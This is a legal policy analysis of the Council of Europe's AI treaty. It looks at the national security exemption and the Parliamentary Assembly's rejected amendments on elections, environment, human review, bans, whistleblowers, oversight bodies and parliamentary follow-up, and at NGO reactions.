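Once the government states that the operation relates to national security, the adopted treaty does not require it to assess beforehand how the scan might affect freedom of assembly, to document the system, or to give demonstrators a way to complain. Demonstrators can still go to court. In a Council of Europe state, they would rely on their rights to privacy and peaceful assembly under the European Convention, and the government would have to show that the scan was lawful, necessary and proportionate.

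A demonstrator who does not know that the service scanned her face has little reason to sue and little evidence if she does. Article 14 of the treaty addresses this by requiring governments to document AI systems that may significantly affect human rights and to give the information to authorised bodies. Governments must inform the people affected only "where appropriate and applicable", so a service might still tell her nothing, but an oversight body would have a record to examine.

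Under the Assembly's wording, the outcome depends on why the service ran the scan. If it had specific intelligence that an armed attacker was in the crowd, the scan was probably necessary, and the government could have restricted the treaty, for example by keeping the list of suspects secret. On a strict reading, the gap in the amendment's drafting would also have let the government skip the documentation. If the service only wanted a record of who attends protests, the government could hardly have called the scan necessary, and the treaty would have applied in full.

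The two texts differ most in that second case. A government could plausibly claim that monitoring protest movements is "related to" national security, but not that recording every participant is necessary to protect it. If the police used the same cameras to find someone who had smashed a window, the treaty would apply under either wording.

National courts and oversight bodies would have had to apply the Assembly's proposed necessity test, because the treaty creates no court and under Article 29 Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The amendment's practical value would have been to make necessity a legal question for those bodies to consider.

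### Reactions since adoption

The sharpest response came from ECNL, which had argued the Conference of INGOs' case in the negotiations. Its *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) complained that governments had "blatantly ignored" every call to avoid blanket exemptions, and praised the Assembly committee's amendments as constructive. It also objected that states may now exclude all AI systems designed, developed or deployed to protect national security. This slightly overstates the exemption, which applies to activities, so a dual-use system remains covered for its other uses.

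A month later, the digital rights network EDRi published a similar criticism, *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024). ECNL wrote that article too, so the two pieces are one organisation's reaction, which EDRi brought to a wider audience.

Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, gave a more detailed legal critique. They misquote Article 3.2 as covering "national interests", which would be far wider than national security, but their argument does not depend on the error. They expect governments to use security as a pretext for avoiding human rights duties, and note that NGOs and UN experts have already documented this with AI. They also contrast the exemption with the European Court of Human Rights' case-by-case balancing. But by their own account, the Court has been inconsistent in how much discretion it allows governments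 on security. A necessity test in the treaty would have been subject to the same uncertainty.

Article 3.2 allows Parties to exempt their security services from the treaty but does not require them to. Babická and Giacomin therefore urge states to rely on the exception only where they can still guarantee human rights. They would also like states to apply the treaty to defence as far as possible. The EU has shown no sign of following this advice. A recital in its 2025 ratification proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention".

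Other governments may never have to state their position, because Article 3.2, unlike Article 3.1.b, lets a government use the security exemption without making a declaration.

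## The nine other amendments, from elections to whistleblowers

The Assembly's other nine amendments, numbered 9.3 to 9.11 in the Opinion, concerned the treaty's duties and follow-up rather than its exemptions. The adopted treaty contains none of their proposed wording, although the Council of Europe's explanatory report touches on several of the subjects.

| Amendment | What the Assembly asked for | Adopted treaty | Explanatory report |
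|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 Elections | "Free and fair elections" among the democratic institutions and processes to protect | Article 5.1 names the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice | Includes free and fair elections in a longer list of examples |
| 9.4 Health and environment | A new article in Chapter III obliging Parties to preserve both | No such article; the preamble mentions both | No comparable duty |
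| 9.5 Judicial review | A reference to courts in the rule on complaints, or in the explanatory report | Article 14.2.c: complaints go to "competent authorities" | These may include oversight bodies; no mention of courts |
| 9.6 Human review | A reference to it among the procedural safeguards | Article 15.1: "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" | Guarantees should include human oversight and review |
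| 9.7 Environment in risk management | Its preservation as a further concern in Article 16 | Article 16 covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Assessments can consider the environment "where appropriate" |
| 9.8 Bans | A duty to create mechanisms for moratoriums, bans or limits | Article 16.4: a duty to "assess the need" for them | Each Party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights |
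| 9.9 Whistleblowers | A new article in Chapter VI protecting them | No such article | Protection from retaliation is "one option, in some cases" |
| 9.10 Oversight bodies | A list of powers, including investigations and complaints | Article 26.2: "necessary powers, expertise and resources" | No list of powers |
| 9.11 Parliaments | A follow-up role for national parliaments and the Assembly | No such article; Chapter VII ends with Article 26 | No such role |

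### What the explanatory report already contained

The points in the last column were in the draft before the Assembly voted, so they do not show that the ministers compromised with the Assembly. The Council of Europe's *Projet de rapport explicatif* (2024), the French version of the draft explanatory report, dates from 26 March and lists free and fair elections in the same place as the final version. In her memorandum of 16 April, published by PACE, Ævarsdóttir described the draft's comments on complaints, human review, the environment, bans and whistleblowers. The final version also has comments on all five.

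Ævarsdóttir had offered to accept additions to the explanatory report on judicial review and oversight powers instead of amendments, but the final report does not contain them. In their request for an opinion, which PACE published, the ministers had offered the Assembly the explanatory report only "for information". The final report's comment on complaints still refers readers to Article 25 for the national oversight bodies, which are in Article 26. The draft contained the same error, and Ævarsdóttir had reproduced it.

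Two passages may be weaker in the final version than in the draft. The French draft said that AI could lead to conflict and even election-related violence, while the final English version mentions only rising tensions and a loss of public trust. Translation may explain that difference. Ævarsdóttir summarised the draft as calling for human review before and after a decision, while the final version has "or" instead of "and", but she may have summarised it loosely.

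The missing reference to elections probably matters least of the nine. The list in Article 5.1 begins with "including", so it is not exhaustive, and Article 5.2 covers people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. A government that ignored AI-generated disinformation during an election campaign could hardly argue that the treaty did not cover this.

### Which requests restored earlier text

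Four of the amendments would have restored text that the negotiators had dropped. According to Ævarsdóttir, earlier drafts contained provisions on health and the environment and on whistleblowers, a reference to human review, and wording on bans similar to hers. The health and environment provision and the reference to human review were still in the December 2023 draft, which recorded the outcome of the CAI's second reading. The negotiators therefore removed them in the third and last reading, during the final three months.

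The other five requests appear to be new. They concern elections, judicial review, the environment in Article 16, oversight powers and parliamentary involvement, and Ævarsdóttir cited no earlier version of the treaty for any of them.

Governments had only recently agreed to remove the four provisions, and some would probably have objected to restoring them. A mention of elections or courts would have been much easier to accept, because it would have confirmed what the explanatory report or existing law already provided. The ministers left these out too, so making a milder request seems not to have helped.

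### Bans: assessing the need or creating the means

If a Party considers a particular use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, Article 16.4 of the treaty requires it to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The article does not require it to act on the assessment. A government could decide that a use violates human rights, consider a ban, and issue only guidance to the agencies concerned.

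Article 4 partly makes up for this. It requires each Party to have measures ensuring that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations, so a government that identified a violation and did nothing would still breach the treaty. But Article 4 lets each Party choose its measures, and it does not require a legal means of stopping a harmful use quickly.

The Assembly's amendment 9.8 would have obliged Parties to take "legislative or other measures" to set up mechanisms in advance for a moratorium, a ban or limitations. A Party could, for example, have passed a law allowing a regulator to suspend an AI system. Without such a law, an authority that discovers a serious problem may have to wait for parliament to act.

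The amendment would also have changed who decides which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. Under the adopted text, a Party has to act only "where it considers" a use incompatible, and the explanatory report confirms that each Party judges this for itself. The Assembly's version applied where uses "are considered incompatible", without specifying by whom. Ævarsdóttir explained that domestic authorities or the Conference of the Parties could make the judgement, and that it could rest on other legal instruments.

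For example, suppose a national court finds that one police force's predictive policing software, which estimates who is likely to commit a crime, violates the right to privacy. Under Article 16.4, the government could obey the judgment but maintain that predictive policing in general is compatible with human rights, and so have nothing to assess. Under the amendment, campaigners could argue that a domestic authority had already found the practice incompatible and that the mechanism for limiting it should apply.

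They might still lose, because the amendment did not settle what happens when a court, a regulator and a ministry disagree. The amendment was also weaker than Ævarsdóttir suggested. She wrote that uses considered incompatible should face a prohibition, a moratorium or appropriate limits, but the text required only "mechanisms" for these. Read literally, a Party could have complied by creating a procedure for banning AI systems, even if it never used it.

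The drafters favour flexibility because they think governments are best placed to make regulatory choices in their own legal and social conditions. In the explanatory report, they reserve bans and moratoriums for unacceptable risks, suggest looking first for ways to reduce the risk, and recommend public consultation and regular review so that a Party can lift a ban. These precautions are sensible, but the amendment would have left each country free to include them in its mechanism, so they are not an argument against it.

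Neither version contains the "red lines" that Amnesty International and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted. Ævarsdóttir noted that the draft explanatory report gave no objective criteria for a ban or examples of prohibited uses, and the final report gives none either. She hoped later instruments would fill the gap, the Conference of the Parties would give examples, and national oversight bodies might propose lists. The EU already bans some uses under its AI Act, so amendment 9.8 would have made more difference in countries without such a law.

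### Health and the environment: from an article to the preamble

The drafts of January and December 2023 had a specific provision on preserving health and the environment, which was gone by March 2024. The draft that PACE published with the ministers' request retained only a statement in the preamble and a reference to "environmental" implications in Article 19, on public consultation. Both are in the adopted treaty with only editorial changes.

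In the preamble, the signatories say the treaty is intended to "encourage the consideration" of wider risks, including those to human health and the environment. A preamble helps readers interpret a treaty but does not impose duties, so a Party that never considers these risks does not breach the treaty.

The Conference of INGOs had asked for the provision to be restored either among the principles in Chapter III or in Article 16 on risk management, and the Assembly asked for both. Amendment 9.4 would have required every Party to "adopt or maintain measures to preserve health and the environment" throughout the lifecycle of AI systems, in line with applicable international and domestic law.

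Ævarsdóttir had the stronger argument on health. The right to health is already in the European Social Charter, the UN's covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights also protects it indirectly. A treaty meant to help governments apply existing rights to AI could have included it without creating a new right. She also recalled the Assembly's 2020 request on medical decisions, for what some have called the right to a human doctor.

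Her argument on the environment relied more on how the law was developing. She acknowledged that the Council of Europe did not yet fully recognise a healthy environment as a separate human right. But at their Reykjavik summit in May 2023, its leaders had noted growing recognition of such a right, and the Court had recently held that states must effectively protect people from the serious effects of climate change. She thought leaving the environment out of the first treaty negotiated after Reykjavik would send "a wrong message".

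The amendment tied the environmental duty to law that already applied to each Party. This addressed the possible objection that environmental protection goes beyond a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it also limited the amendment's effect. A country with strict rules on the energy and water use of data centres would have had to apply them to AI, but one with few such rules would have had little more to do than before. The main gain would have been that people could hold governments to account on environmental protection, under a duty that could have grown as the law developed.

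Amendment 9.7 would have added "the preservation of the environment" to four places in Article 16, requiring Parties to identify, monitor and address environmental harm along with harm to human rights. Ævarsdóttir considered this especially important if the ministers rejected the separate article. But the amendment did not mention health, so adopting it alone would have left health only in the preamble.

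Currently, Parties must examine an AI system's environmental effects only where these also threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a data centre's generators pollute the air enough to harm neighbours' health, a risk assessment may have to cover the pollution. The government can choose whether to assess the data centre's electricity use alone, since under the explanatory report an assessment "can" consider the environment but does not have to.

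The adopted Article 16 is nevertheless stronger than the March draft on a point the Assembly had not raised. In the draft, risk management measures "should" do seven things, such as monitor for harm, document risks and, where appropriate, test systems before first use. The final text drops that "should", so the earlier "shall" applies to the whole list and the recommendations become duties. Changes with legal effect were therefore still possible after March.

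### Human review, courts and whistleblowers

Without the Assembly's amendment, the treaty contains no firm duty to provide human review, but its explanatory report gives fairly detailed guidance. The report recommends that a person be able to review a decision that affects human rights, before or after it takes effect, and that reviewers have the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment would have added only the words "human review" to Article 15.1, but they would have been part of a binding text. CAHAI, the preparatory committee, had gone further, recommending a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that AI makes or informs, unless other legitimate grounds outweigh it.

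Article 15.1 applies only where an AI system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of human rights, a threshold the amendment would not have changed. The explanatory report lets each Party judge what is significant. Ævarsdóttir warned that governments should not take this to mean that less serious cases need no human review.

The amendment on judicial review would have made explicit that "competent authorities" include courts, which the phrase is already broad enough to cover. This could have helped someone whose government offered only an internal complaints office, but it would not have given everyone a right to a judge. Ævarsdóttir accepted that the European Convention on Human Rights does not always require a remedy to come from a court, and she wanted the reference to judicial review to apply only as far as each Party's existing obligations went.

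The loss is greater for whistleblowers. Amendment 9.9 would have obliged every Party to protect people who report AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report merely suggests "some form of protection from retaliation", and only for internal whistleblowers. It refers to a non-binding 2014 recommendation that the Committee of Ministers addressed to member states, not to countries such as the United States or Japan.

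CAHAI had recommended a provision on whistleblowers in 2021. Employees often know about faults their employer has not disclosed, and without their reports a regulator may not know where to look. The treaty's other sources of information, such as documentation and government reports, depend largely on the organisations whose conduct is in question.

### Oversight bodies with named powers

Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one body to oversee compliance with the treaty. The body must act independently and impartially and have the powers it needs, but the treaty does not list those powers. Amendment 9.10 would have specified investigative powers, the power to act on complaints, periodic reporting, promotion, public awareness and consultation on how the government implements the treaty.

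Investigative and complaint powers would have mattered most to people affected by AI. If a city's software wrongly flags a woman's welfare application as suspected fraud, Article 14 entitles her to complain to a competent authority, which need not be the oversight body. If that authority cannot investigate, it may have to rely on what the city and its software supplier choose to disclose.

With both powers, the oversight body could have accepted her complaint, demanded the records that Article 14 requires governments to keep, and checked whether the software had made the same mistake with other applicants. Her complaint could then have led to a correction for everyone affected, while an ordinary appeal might have changed only the decision in her case.

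Ævarsdóttir thought governments could also have used these bodies' periodic reports in the reports they must submit to the Conference of the Parties, and could have consulted the bodies on bans. Where a country had several bodies, they could have shared the powers.

The amendment did not include the power to fine an organisation, order changes to a system or suspend its use, so an oversight body could have proved a violation without being able to end it. It also did not strengthen the bodies' independence, which the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions had criticised as insufficient. The explanatory report allows a Party to place oversight functions inside government bodies that supervise AI, as long as they keep enough distance from those they oversee.

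Governments had a practical reason to prefer general wording. Many already have data protection authorities, equality bodies and human rights institutions with different powers, and a fixed list might have forced some to change their laws. But this does not explain why the explanatory report gives no examples, since examples there would not have been binding.

### The parliamentary article and the Assembly's role since

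Amendment 9.11 would have invited national parliaments to take part in following up and reviewing the treaty's implementation, and the Assembly to "regularly take stock" of it. Ævarsdóttir modelled the amendment on Article 70 of the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. Article 70 contains similar invitations and also requires governments to send their parliaments the reports of GREVIO, the convention's independent expert group.

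The AI treaty has no such expert group, so the amendment included no equivalent of that last duty. Parliamentarians would have had to rely largely on their governments' accounts or gather evidence themselves. Still, a treaty article would have given them a recognised reason to hold hearings and ask ministers for information.

The Assembly's role may have been harder for non-European governments to accept. Ævarsdóttir justified it as a way to follow implementation "by member States", but the amendment was not limited to them. It would have invited European parliamentarians to assess Canada or Japan as well.

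The adopted treaty does not give the Assembly a role by name. Under Article 28, only a Party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers may propose amendments. The Assembly's best route to a role is Article 23, under which the Parties consult on cooperation with "relevant stakeholders". The explanatory report includes in this group any bodies that can make the follow-up more effective, which could include the Assembly.

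Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit statement that other Council of Europe bodies could attend the Conference as observers. Without one, the Assembly can attend only if it is invited or if the Conference's rules of procedure allow it. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, so the Assembly's request to participate is still unresolved.

In the Opinion, the Assembly also offered to help prepare the further instruments that a framework convention needs and promised new reports on AI. Ævarsdóttir suggested rules for particular fields, including policing, justice, health care, migration and the running of elections. The Assembly's later work on AI includes Recommendation 2300 (2025), to which the Committee of Ministers replied in 2026.
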